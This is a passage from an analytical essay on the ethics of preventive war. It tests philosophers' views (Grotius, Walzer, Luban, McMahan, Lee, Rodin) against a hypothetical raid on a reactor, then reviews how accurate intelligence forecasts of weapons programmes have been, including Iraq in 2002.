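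### How the finding goes wrong

The most common failure is selective use. When governments apply the duty to prevent to North Korea but not to China, they are deciding by the size of the target. Governments applied earlier doctrines selectively too. The Reagan administration justified support for rebels abroad by the principle that legitimate government rests on consent, but as Chesterman points out, it kept normal relations with Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Indonesia. Research quoted by Etzioni on ten interventions before 1999 found that governments used humanitarian language most stridently where the humanitarian motive was weakest.

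Some selectivity is inevitable and even sensible, because a just cause does not justify a war that would fail or spread. That is a reason to hold back from attacking China, but it does not settle whether China has kept its rights. If the theory treats these as the same question, every government can see that states are protected when they are too strong to attack, and a government that fears being next has a motive to finish its bomb quickly.

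Judging by regime type also produces mistakes in both directions. South Africa, which Feinstein and Slaughter cite to show that the existing treaties can give a state a way back from a weapons programme, is an awkward example for them. Its government denied most of its people the vote, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. India was a democracy when it tested a nuclear device in 1974, so a government with an open press can still run a secret programme. Many closed societies have no such programme, but if regime type counts as half the evidence against them, a few ambiguous purchases may be enough to supply the rest.

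The remaining danger is that the accuser acts as judge. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983, after a violent coup on the island, shows how far this can go. Washington cited an invitation from Grenada's Governor-General, a request from neighbouring states and the safety of American citizens. As Chesterman recounts, the invitation supposedly arrived the day before the landings, when preparations were far advanced, and *The Economist*, which supported the invasion, concluded that it was almost certainly a fabrication. Nothing in the regional treaty that American officials relied on could justify force against a member. Washington claimed the island's authorities were preventing Americans from leaving, but Canada said it had flown a chartered plane to and from the island on the day of the invasion. Eleven members of the Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the operation, but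 the United States vetoed it.

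## Can force be justified before any attack is planned?

The argument for preclusive intervention relies on the size of the danger and the likelihood that the chance to remove it will pass, so it can apply even to a state that has broken no rule. Velda, which never joined the NPT and is openly seeking a bomb, is a good test because nobody can say that it has cheated. Suppose that it is about to finish a reactor that will produce plutonium. Technicians will load the fuel in six weeks, and from then on bombing the reactor would spread radioactive material over the nearby towns. Velda's president often says that Estmark has no right to exist, but as far as anyone can tell his government has no plan to attack it. Sixty scientists and engineers work at the site by day, and twenty conscripts guard it round the clock. Negotiations and sanctions have failed, and Estmark's air force could destroy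 the reactor this month.

Estmark's government might argue as follows:

1. Once Velda has the bomb, it will probably use it against Estmark, and the harm would be both grave and unjust.
2. Estmark can remove the danger now. Later it could not, or only at a far higher cost.
3. Peaceful means have failed.
4. A state may use force against a grave and unjust danger that it cannot remove later or by peaceful means.
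5. Therefore Estmark may destroy the reactor now.

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan writes that many people find preventive war intuitively justified on roughly the first three of these grounds. His version of the first condition is stricter, requiring compelling evidence that the other state *will* attack unjustly at some point. Evidence that Velda could attack, or that its bomb would be terrible, is not enough. The first three premises are factual claims, which better intelligence might confirm or refute. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether it leaves something out.

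### Versions of the argument

Governments and their advisers emphasise different premises. The argument that the window for a strike is closing relies on the second premise. Like Michael Schmitt's "last window of opportunity", it concerns only when to strike and gives no reason to think that Velda will ever attack.

An older version appeals to the balance of power. Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, describes it as the usual reasoning behind preventive attacks. A state whose opponent is growing stronger decides that it is better to fight now, with the advantage, than later without it. Sparta went to war with Athens on this calculation. This is a weak argument for premise 1, because most states that grow stronger do not attack the neighbours who worry about them.

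The argument that some rulers cannot be deterred is more relevant. In a June 2002 speech at West Point, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007), President George W. Bush said that deterrence and containment would not work against "unbalanced dictators" who could fire weapons of mass destruction on missiles or secretly pass them to terrorists. His administration's National Security Strategy, published that September and reprinted in part by The Irish Times as *'We cannot let our enemies strike first'*, claimed that such weapons had been a last resort in the Cold War but that America's new enemies saw them as "weapons of choice".

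If that is true of Velda's president, premise 1 is much easier to believe. But the strategy's best evidence concerned terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no state to lose, whereas a dictator has a capital, an army and a palace guard to lose. McMahan agrees that terrorists are hard to deter, but observes that an enemy can threaten a tyrant with the loss of the forces he needs to control his own people.

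Under the heading *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, the strategy also said that states must "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". It noted that lawyers had "often" made pre-emption depend on an imminent threat. McMahan objects that "often" implies lawyers had sometimes dropped this condition, when the real dispute was whether even an imminent threat is enough. He agrees with the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan that the administration was abandoning the imminence requirement while claiming to update it. Vice President Dick Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003, when he asked since when terrorists and tyrants had announced their intentions, "politely putting us on notice before they strike". His question deserves an answer, because it is not obvious why the timing of an attack should make a moral difference.

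### Fear as a reason for war

In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius called it "quite untenable" to take up arms against a growing power merely because it may do harm if it becomes too great. In a passage quoted in Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse's *Preventive war is wrong* (2025), he wrote that this concern might affect whether a war is useful, but not whether it is just, because in human life "complete security is never guaranteed to us". The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez had earlier condemned preventive war as a pagan principle, with Sparta in mind.

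Reichberg and Syse published their article on 23 June 2025, ten days after Israel began bombing Iran and just after the United States joined. They describe Israel's justification as a chain of "what ifs" that amounts to a calculus of fear. They argue that without a just cause, meeting the other tests of a just war, such as last resort and proportionality, can at best mitigate the wrong.

One objection to using force before any attack is planned is that retributive justice looks backward, so nobody can administer it in advance. A government could answer that it is protecting itself, not seeking retribution. The objection from equity is harder to answer. Almost any state might one day attack its neighbour, so if that possibility were enough to justify force, every state would have a just cause against every other. Grotius's words count heavily against the balance-of-power argument for force,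 but they count less against using force on an enemy who has resolved to attack and is only waiting for the means.

The older tradition was not unanimous either. In his *Introduction* to a volume on the ethics of preventive war, Deen Chatterjee reports that the philosopher Larry May contrasts Grotius with the Italian jurist Alberico Gentili, who would allow a first strike even with little evidence that the danger was imminent. Whitley Kaufman's *What's Wrong With Preventive War?* (2005) argues that just war doctrine permits preventive war if it meets the ordinary requirements, such as necessity and proportionality. Kaufman also cites Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist who listed providing for future safety among the three lawful purposes of war.

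The American philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a middle position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He allowed a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", which requires three conditions. The enemy must have shown a manifest intent to injure. Its active preparations must make that intent a positive danger. And waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought that Israel met this standard in 1967. His test is looser than Webster's in the *Caroline* dispute because the attack need not be imminent, but it still requires that the enemy be preparing to attack.

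Velda meets only the condition about waiting. Its president's speeches are hostile, but such speeches are common. Building a reactor is preparation to own a weapon, and Estmark would have to show that Velda was also preparing to use one.

### Why a general permission would multiply wars

Walzer also feared that if states accepted the preventive argument, they would fight "innumerable and fruitless wars". The American legal philosopher David Luban (2004) centres his case on this worry in *Preventive War*. He evaluates the general rule rather than any single war, asking what would happen if states mostly followed a rule that let them strike whenever fighting early looked better than waiting.

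Allowing force before any attack is planned would make far more wars permissible. Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that India and Pakistan could each claim the right to attack the other, and Luban adds the examples of North Korea and Japan, and Ethiopia and Eritrea. During the Cold War, either superpower could have claimed this right whenever it saw a military opening. The decision to attack would also depend on the questions people are worst at judging. Reasonable people disagree about remote dangers, and few think clearly when the stakes are very high. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will want in five years. Once the war has begun, nobody can find out whether the predicted attack would have happened.

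The rule would also create the danger it was meant to remove. Luban draws on the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who described two people who might each have to shoot the other in self-defence, to stop the other from doing the same. The Oxford philosopher Henry Shue (2005) argues in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* that under a settled rule against striking first, each rival has good reason to expect the other to wait, so each can safely wait. Once both may strike preventively, each has reason to fear a strike and therefore to launch one. Shue admits that the prohibition removes only one motive for war, since states may still attack out of hatred or greed, but he considers fear a common and powerful motive.

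Lee describes how a single raid, such as the one Estmark proposes, has effects similar to those of a general rule. After one attack breaks a rule, other governments condemn the next attack less severely. The first attack also gives aggressors a pretext and weakens deterrence, which works only if a state that behaves peacefully can expect to be left alone.

McMahan adds a test of consistency. The Bush administration relied mainly on three claims about Iraq: that it had weapons of mass destruction, that it had recently waged aggressive war, and that it had threatened the United States. Critics pointed out that the same could be said of the United States, yet nobody in Washington thought this made the United States liable to attack. The administration might have replied that only unjust threats count. McMahan thinks this is correct in principle but of little practical help, because most citizens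 of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are not.

The strength of Luban's prediction of more wars depends on what would happen without preventive war. Supporters of preventive war expect a small war now to replace a large one later, and nobody can run the experiment. Luban cites the twentieth century, when states that treated war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people. That record shows how destructive conquest is, but it can't isolate the effect of a doctrine of prevention. Schelling's mechanism is a better reason to believe Luban, because it requires only two frightened governments acting in good faith.

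### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban defends a narrow permission for preventive war against rogue states, which he identifies by militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence that bears the ideology out, and a growing capacity to act on it. He argues that an attack by such a state may be imminent in the sense that it is very probable, even if it is not close. Hitler, for example, had preached aggression from the start of his career, and by 1935 or 1936, with Germany rearming and then marching into the Rhineland, Britain and France had enough evidence to know what he meant to do.

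He then restricts the permission so that it does not bring back the wars he wanted to rule out:

- Only the likely victim may act. Iraq might have attacked Iran or Israel, so on this view the United States had no right of preventive war against it.
- The threat must be to people and their homeland. Japan depended on imported raw materials that the US Navy could cut off, so a rule that also protected prosperity would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor.
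- The gravity of the threat must come from what the target state intends. Otherwise a state that knowingly emitted greenhouse gases on a large scale would become a legitimate target.
- A state that is likely to acquire weapons of mass destruction and give them to terrorists falls within the exception. A general right against states with links to terrorism would be far too wide, since it would expose dozens of countries to attack.

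Luban also argues that a government should not call an attack imminent just because the risk accumulates over many years. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10 per cent, this reaches 80 per cent in a little over fifteen years, which would be enough for a government that treated 80 per cent as the threshold for imminence. In Luban's view, however, an annual risk of 10 per cent suggests an enemy with no present intention to attack, and the total mostly reflects the chance that circumstances will change. The judgement has to rest on the enemy's record, policy and probable intentions.

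These restrictions have odd results for technologies that threaten everyone. The rule that only the victim may act barely limits who may use force against a pathogen like Norland's, because every country is a potential victim. The requirement of hostile intent rules out force against Kestria, which means no harm, even though its industrial bacterium might kill more people than Velda's bomb. Luban's exception applies to would-be aggressors and does not permit force to prevent accidents.

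Velda probably falls outside it too. Its president is hostile and its capacity is growing, but Luban looks for a record of violence, and Velda has not attacked anyone. Luban's criteria are better than asking whether a state is a democracy, because most of them concern conduct that outsiders can observe.

### McMahan on timing and evidence

Arguments from consequences show that a permission may be dangerous, but not that a particular attack wrongs anyone. McMahan takes up that question and begins by siding with the preventive argument. All defence is in a sense preventive, because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attack that is under way or about to begin is obviously significant because it is very good evidence of harm to come, but it does not guarantee it. The attacker may be incompetent, change his mind or fall ill, while a more distant harm may be nearly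 certain.

McMahan illustrates this with his Paralysis Case. In about a week an illness will leave you completely paralysed for a time. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to a confederate, and you find a diary in which he has worked out the details and written that the prospect of punishment will not stop him. The police don't believe you because your enemy, a former psychiatrist, has persuaded them that you are delusional. Only one hospital can keep you alive, and you have no other way to protect yourself. McMahan thinks that you may kill him now.

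The criminal law generally forbids preventive killing, but McMahan argues that the reasons for this do not apply here. One reason is that people with time to spare should go to the police, but in the Paralysis Case the police have failed. Another is that a potential attacker may still repent, but an attacker with his arm raised may repent too. McMahan mentions women who killed their violent husbands while the men slept. Courts have refused them the defence of self-defence even while accepting that they reasonably feared for their lives.

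War gives another reason to doubt that a threat must be imminent to justify force. *War as Self-Defense* (McMahan 2004) discusses the philosopher David Rodin's observation that soldiers fighting a defensive war may attack enemies who are asleep or retreating, even though those enemies pose no imminent threat to anyone.

McMahan asks what the people under the bombs have done to lose their right not to be killed, a question none of the four premises addresses. If they have done nothing, they are not liable to be killed, and an attack may be prudent without being just. Without this objection, premise 4 would stand, and Estmark would need only good enough evidence that force was necessary and proportionate.

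He compares preventive war with punishment. A society that punished people solely to prevent future crimes could still consistently refuse to punish anyone who had committed no offence, because only an offence would make a person liable to punishment. The law of conspiracy supports this, since it lets the police act early only by making certain kinds of preparation crimes in themselves.

In the Future Killer Case, doctors discover a rare combination of genes whose carriers have a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, even with the best treatment. They find it in a five-year-old boy who bullies his playmates and torments animals but has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to confine him for life. McMahan calls this quarantine because it is justified by the need to protect others, whatever the boy has done. Confinement would still wrong him. Society would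 owe him compensation that it does not owe a convicted murderer, and might have to go to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life. Killing him would be impermissible if confinement could protect others, but might become proportionate if nothing else would work.

The two cases therefore give different reasons for using force. The enemy in the Paralysis Case has made himself liable to attack. The boy keeps his rights, but the need to save innocent people overrides them. An attack on people like the boy needs a much stronger justification, and McMahan doubts that many kinds of evidence short of actual aggression could supply it.

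Traditional just war theory, which Walzer defends, holds that soldiers are legitimate targets because they actively pose a threat. Soldiers who are not fighting or about to fight pose no such threat, so on this view a preventive war has no legitimate targets. McMahan rejects this criterion and bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, which means that someone could become liable before an attack begins.

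### How someone becomes liable early

McMahan describes three ways a person can become liable to defensive force before planning an attack. The clearest is to commit an offence that increases the risk of a later attack. He imagines a drunken, jealous husband who is holding his wife captive in their house and has threatened to beat her if she leaves. The army will send him abroad in two days, which will end her captivity, but she reasonably fears that he will kill her first. Killing him only to escape two days of captivity would be disproportionate, but McMahan thinks she may kill him, even while he sleeps, to end the captivity and remove the threat to her life. Cheating on his taxes would not make the husband liable, but holding her captive does, because it would justify some defensive force by itself and also helps him to kill her.

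A state can commit an offence of this kind by acquiring weapons it has bound itself not to have. McMahan thinks Iraq might have been liable to preventive action in 2003 if it had really held such weapons in breach of the 1991 ceasefire. Norland's secret work on a pathogen could count in the same way, because it violates a treaty and brings an attack closer, but Velda has made no such promise.

Planning an attack is another way, and it covers the enemy with the diary, who has taken the first steps in a series of acts meant to end in a killing. McMahan puts Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor roughly in this group, although he admits that Israel had no specific attack at a specific time to fear. That admission damages his classification, because a reactor and a hostile government do not amount to a plan. Estmark's evidence has the same gap.

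McMahan's last and most controversial case involves intention alone. In this variant of the Paralysis Case, the enemy makes no preparations but decides to kill you, and tells you so because he wants you to know you have lost. McMahan thinks the enemy is already liable, because his decision has greatly increased your chance of being murdered and left you to choose between killing him and living with that risk. The announcement matters only as evidence of his intention. McMahan concedes that this view is unorthodox, since domestic and international law require an act, and he knows of no Catholic theorist who held that a wicked intention by itself makes a person a legitimate target.

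The practical effect is small because nobody has what McMahan calls an "intentionometer", a device that would infallibly detect what other people intend and how strongly. Governments are harder to read than individuals because their policy results from many people with conflicting aims. McMahan invites readers to check how many predictions about states in last year's newspapers came true.

### Soldiers who have not yet joined in any wrong

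Even with perfect evidence, preventive force against a state raises a problem that force against a lone attacker does not. Political leaders and senior officers plan wars, but preventive attacks kill soldiers who may know nothing of the plans. McMahan thinks that attacking the leaders instead would usually backfire, and would weaken a useful convention against assassination. The soldiers are in much the same position as the five-year-old boy, except that many of them will have left the army before the feared war, so they would not fight in it even if the forecast about their state were accurate.

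McMahan rejects as far too permissive the idea of extending liability to soldiers because they are disposed to obey an unjust order. Nearly all soldiers have had that disposition, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most civilians have it too when someone with apparent authority tells them to hurt a stranger.

He finds more merit in an argument from enlistment. A volunteer commits himself in advance to fight when ordered. If his government later begins to plan an unjust war, his earlier choice contributes to the threat, and he may share responsibility for it without knowing of the plan. Conscripts bear much less responsibility, so a preventive attack on them must meet a much stricter proportionality test.

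Chatterjee's introduction summarises a later chapter in which McMahan points out an unsettling result of the view that people who serve under extreme coercion are not liable. On that view, a country with universal conscription and savage penalties for refusal might be immune from preventive attack, while a country with a volunteer army would not be, so a dictator could protect his forces by treating them worse.

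By McMahan's own account, enlistment makes a volunteer responsible only once his government starts to plan an unjust attack, because before then there is no threat for it to contribute to. So if nobody has planned an attack and the state has committed no relevant offence, even volunteers have done nothing to make themselves liable to preclusive force.

McMahan concludes that preventive war can in principle be just, but that in practice it will almost always mean deliberately attacking people with little or no liability. A state could override their rights only if the consequences of holding back would be disastrous, judged impartially. He calls that burden very difficult to meet, "though not impossible".

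### Must the target have begun?

Lee holds that a preventive attack cannot meet the demand for liability. He replaces imminence with the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein's standard that an attack must be "incipient", meaning that the enemy has embarked on it in an apparently irrevocable way. A state that strikes then is acting pre-emptively and may be within its rights. Before that point the target has only an intention to attack, which Lee denies is enough to make it liable. Weapons of mass destruction do not change this, because they make waiting more dangerous without altering what the target has done.

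Lee and McMahan disagree less than they seem to. Lee accepts that the law may punish conspirators who have taken some step to set their intention in motion, so he could treat the diarist in the Paralysis Case as having begun to act. They do disagree about bare intentions, and there most legal opinion supports Lee. But Lee's standard is unstable because he uses the lenient rule on conspiracy to explain Dinstein's stricter one. A conspirator's first step may be small and easy to reverse, whereas Dinstein requires something close to a point of no return. A state that is secretly planning a war could therefore meet the conspiracy rule but not Dinstein's.

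He also says preventive force can never be a last resort, because there is always time to negotiate, find allies or strengthen deterrence. This is a fair objection to Estmark's plan, since Estmark could still try to deter Velda after the reactor starts up. His argument that preventive force is usually disproportionate is weaker against Estmark. He says the danger lies in the rulers' intentions, so removing it requires a war to overthrow them. That would be a serious objection to an invasion, but Estmark is planning one air raid.

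Lee thinks a very great advantage could outweigh the prohibition, as Walzer allows in what he calls a supreme emergency, but he doubts that anyone could demonstrate such an advantage. He also considers a restricted permission, such as one requiring an international body's approval. He fears that it would lack the clear line that makes a flat ban effective, because states would have to apply it through disputed and self-interested judgements.

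Rodin also requires a wrongful act before force can be justified. In a 2026 podcast interview with William Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he describes a man having an affair with a violent man's wife. The husband is searching through papers that include an incriminating letter, and the lover knows almost for certain that the husband will find it and try to kill him. Rodin says the lover may not kill the husband, who is only looking through papers. Rodin does allow force long before the harm would occur. If someone pulls a lever on a machine that will kill you in a year, and you can stop him only today, you may act today, because he has already begun to attack you.

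Rodin then presents what he calls the conspiracy paradox. Suppose a hostile intention and active preparation are together wrongful enough to justify force. A state that publishes a doctrine of preventive war and plans its operations accordingly also intends to attack and is preparing to do so. By its own standard it is a legitimate target, and its enemy's preparations would be defensive. Gildea suggests the reply that one side is good and started nothing. Rodin answers that, between two suspicious rivals, each side's fear increases the other's, and it is hard to tell when either upset the balance.

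The paradox is less damaging to a carefully limited doctrine. A state may intend to strike only those who are preparing an unjust attack. Deterrence also rests on a conditional intention to use force, so if every such intention were wrongful, few armed states would be innocent. But Rodin's argument shows that Estmark's own conduct is relevant. If Estmark's air force has rehearsed the raid for two years, Velda's wish for a bomb looks more defensive.

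Kaufman accepts that preventive force can be moral but would hold states to the Charter, which reserves it to the Security Council. Individual states would regain the right only if the Council proved wholly ineffective, and in 2005 he did not think it had. On this view, a single veto does not free Estmark to act. Michael Blake, another contributor to the volume that Chatterjee introduces, would also keep the legal ban, because it makes states present their evidence to an impartial audience.

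Requiring Security Council authorisation may be a good way to prevent mistakes and abuse, but it does not answer McMahan's objection, because a vote does not change what a conscript in Velda has done. If the guards are not liable when Estmark bombs them on its own, they are not liable when the Council orders the same raid.

### The strike on the reactor

These positions give different verdicts on Estmark's plan:

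| Position | Does Estmark have a just cause? | The people at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Grotius | No. Possible future harm may make the raid useful but cannot make it just. | Killing them would be unjust. |
| Walzer | No. Velda is not preparing to attack. | The guards are doing nothing that threatens Estmark. |
| Luban | Only if Velda's record and ideology make it a rogue state. | The usual limits of necessity and proportionality apply. |
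| McMahan | Probably not, unless Velda commits a relevant offence or there is evidence of a plan or a settled intention. | Each person's liability depends on his own responsibility for an unjust threat. |
| Lee | No. No attack is incipient, and only an extreme emergency could outweigh that. | They are not liable. |
| Kaufman | Yes, if force is necessary and proportionate, but only the Council may order it. | Their deaths count against the raid when judging proportionality. |

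The reactor has no rights. Destroying it would violate Velda's sovereignty and deprive its people of something they paid for, but if Estmark turned out to be wrong, it could apologise and pay for a new one. McMahan treats the absence of human targets as an important part of the case for the Osirak raid, although by most accounts that raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. If Estmark could disable an empty building, the objection about killing innocent people would no longer apply, but the arguments about precedent and Velda's right to run its own affairs would remain.

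The twenty guards are conscripts who did not choose the programme and may not know what the building is for. They are the least liable people there. Firing at Estmark's aircraft makes them liable only if the raid is just, which Estmark has to prove. If the raid is unjust, the guards are defending their country against aggression, and killing them for it is a further wrong.

The scientists contribute far more, and knowingly. If Velda intended an unjust attack, those who understood this and carried on would share responsibility for the threat. In the case described, though, there is no plan, and many of them may sincerely believe they are building a deterrent. A metallurgist, a cooling-system technician and a cleaner contribute in very different degrees, but a bomb would endanger them all. A strike timed to catch the scientists at work needs a separate justification from a strike on the building,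 because their deaths would be part of its purpose. Since no attack is planned, the threat that might justify killing them has not yet arisen.

Estmark can reduce these deaths by attacking at night, when the scientists are at home, or by telephoning a warning an hour ahead. A warning would not save the reactor, which cannot be moved in an hour, but it would alert the air defences and put Estmark's pilots in greater danger. The pilots should accept a good deal of that extra risk, because the guards have done nothing to forfeit their lives and the pilots are endangering them.

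## How well forecasts of weapons programmes have done

The verdicts on Estmark's raid all assume that its intelligence about Velda is sound. Estmark would kill guards and engineers to remove a danger that never existed if the intelligence is wrong, and it may lose a city if it ignores intelligence that is right. Governments have made forecasts of this kind since the 1940s, and enough of the files are now open to check many of them against what happened.

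### Five claims in one forecast

A government that calls a programme a danger only intervention can remove is making five claims:

1. The programme exists.
2. It will succeed.
3. It will do so by a certain date.
4. Its owner will use the result or lose control of it.
5. Nothing milder than the proposed intervention will stop it.

Suppose Estmark's analysts think each of these five claims is 80 per cent likely, and the claims are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the whole forecast is about twice as likely to be wrong as right, even though each claim is likely. If each claim were 90 per cent likely, the chance would be 59 per cent, and at 70 per cent it would be 17 per cent.

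In practice, the claims are seldom independent. A ruler who starves his army of funds to pay for a pathogen laboratory is probably more likely both to succeed and to use what he gets. Such links can raise the probability that all the claims are true, but never above that of the least likely claim. Analysts can allow for them by estimating how probable each claim is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the estimates. For Norland, Estmark might settle on 90 per cent that the laboratories are making a weapon, 70 per cent that the weapon will work, 60 per cent that it will be ready within two years, 20 per cent that Norland will then release it or let it escape, and 70 per cent that inspections and sanctions will fail. The product is about 5 per cent. Certainty that the laboratories are making a weapon would raise this only to about 6 per cent, whereas doubling the estimate for release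 or escape would double it.

Five per cent may still be too much when millions of lives are at stake, and how certain one must be is a separate question. Being wrong about the date also matters less than being wrong about whether the programme exists, because the danger comes later than forecast and there is time to try something else.

### Iraq

In September 2002, while Washington was debating war with Iraq, several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a paper that gives the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* notes that the agencies had never written one on Iraq's weapons programmes, and that their last thorough joint assessment was from December 2000. They finished the estimate by 1 October.

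In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the National Intelligence Council judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the previous year. It also believed that mobile plants could produce as much biological agent in three to six months as Iraq had made in all the years before the 1991 Gulf War.

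The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The agencies also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

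The agencies had little confidence in their judgement of whether Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt them if he expected an attack that threatened his regime. By this reasoning, an invasion would make him more likely to use the weapons. The CIA published an unclassified version of their assessment three days later. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, quotes its statement that all "intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". This gave readers little idea of how much the State Department's analysts disagreed with the other agencies about the programme.

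UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work, and a commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles with more than the permitted range. In January the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. According to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), he expected to be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months if Iraq cooperated. ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far* reports that by mid-February Blix's teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions.

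Both men reported again on 7 March, at the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its programme. His experts had traced the design history of the tubes and concluded that Iraq wanted them for rockets. They had also compared the documents behind the claim about uranium from Niger with genuine letters from that country's government, and found that they were not authentic. Blix was more guarded. Iraq was destroying missiles under his supervision, but it had been slow to cooperate, and only ten of the 38 people his commission had asked to interview privately had accepted its terms. He said he needed months to finish, not weeks or years. The inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day.

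The inspectors had not proved that Iraq was disarmed. In June, Blix acknowledged in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) that the list of weapons Iraq had failed to account for was as long as ever. He warned against concluding that something exists just because it is unaccounted for. But ElBaradei's team had discredited the central evidence for a nuclear programme before the war began.

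After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of weapons experts, could search wherever it liked. The Acronym Institute reports that by October 2003 its first head, David Kay, had found a secret network of laboratories but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the group's main findings on 30 September 2004. *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, in Arms Control Today, reports that he told the Senate Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. According to PBS (2004), he also said that Saddam had planned to start again once sanctions ended.

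That plan gives defenders of the invasion an argument, because Iraq was increasingly evading the sanctions. By the National Intelligence Council's figures, its illicit income, mostly from oil, rose from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion in 2002. But the sanctions had kept Saddam from rebuilding his weapons programmes for twelve years, and his plan depended on their removal. Iraq did not have the active programmes it was accused of having, and the claim that nothing milder than war would work was at best unproven.

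The *Case Study* of Iraq published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed, traces the agencies' errors to a shortage of information and poor handling of what they had. Nearly everything they knew about the mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. The President's daily briefings made matters worse, because a series of short articles could look like mounting confirmation when they all relied on the same source.

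The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but CIA analysts asked mainly whether they *could* serve in centrifuges, and dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Army specialists in conventional weapons encouraged them by wrongly advising that such tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Even the Energy Department, which was right about the tubes, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases, the regrouping of scientists and the reports about African uranium.

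### Programmes that analysts missed

Analysts have also underestimated real programmes. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb varied near the end of the Second World War (Houghton 2014, in *(W)Archives*). In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable mid-1953, and it repeated those dates the following summer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials learned of the test when an aircraft picked up the fallout.

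A few years earlier the Americans had correctly concluded that Germany was well behind in the race for a bomb. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Vince Houghton tries to explain why they did worse with the Soviet Union. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton's answer is that General Leslie Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort against Germany, whereas nobody had comparable authority over the later effort against the Soviet Union. That may be part of the explanation, but Stalin's police state was also much harder to spy on.

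The error over Iraq before 1991 was larger. In November 1990 American analysts had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme and inferred that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. Inspectors and defectors then revealed work on several methods of enriching uranium, and the agencies conceded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. One method used calutrons, large electromagnets that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about a very large magnet. The physicist André Gsponer guessed the purpose and tried without success to raise the alarm. His claim that Western governments must have known about the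 programme and let it run is speculation.

Analysts had been surprised in 1991 and were afraid of being fooled again, which contributed to their mistake in 2002. Their forecasts of when Iraq could have a bomb became almost meaningless. In 1997 they believed Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for one, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun.

### The average and the alarm

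Famous failures are a biased sample of forecasts. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and finds that nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy was very poor in the late 1950s and high in the 1960s, and the study attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes. A scholar writing for Good Authority, a politics website, calculates that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while estimates by continental European services were wrong half the time.

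These figures are encouraging, but they do not give the chance that a particular alarm is true. Suppose that ten states out of a hundred are seeking a bomb, and that analysts judge 90 per cent of cases correctly, both among these states and among the rest. They will identify nine of the ten but wrongly accuse nine of the other ninety, so half of their alarms will be false. Most countries have no weapons programme, so an intelligence service can achieve high average accuracy by reporting that they have none.

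*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, an archival study of American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina, finds that agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. A state's attitude to non-proliferation treaties gave useful clues to its plans, but more information about intentions did not in itself make estimates more accurate. The arms-race exception is a problem for Estmark, since states that consider preventive force are usually assessing a rival.

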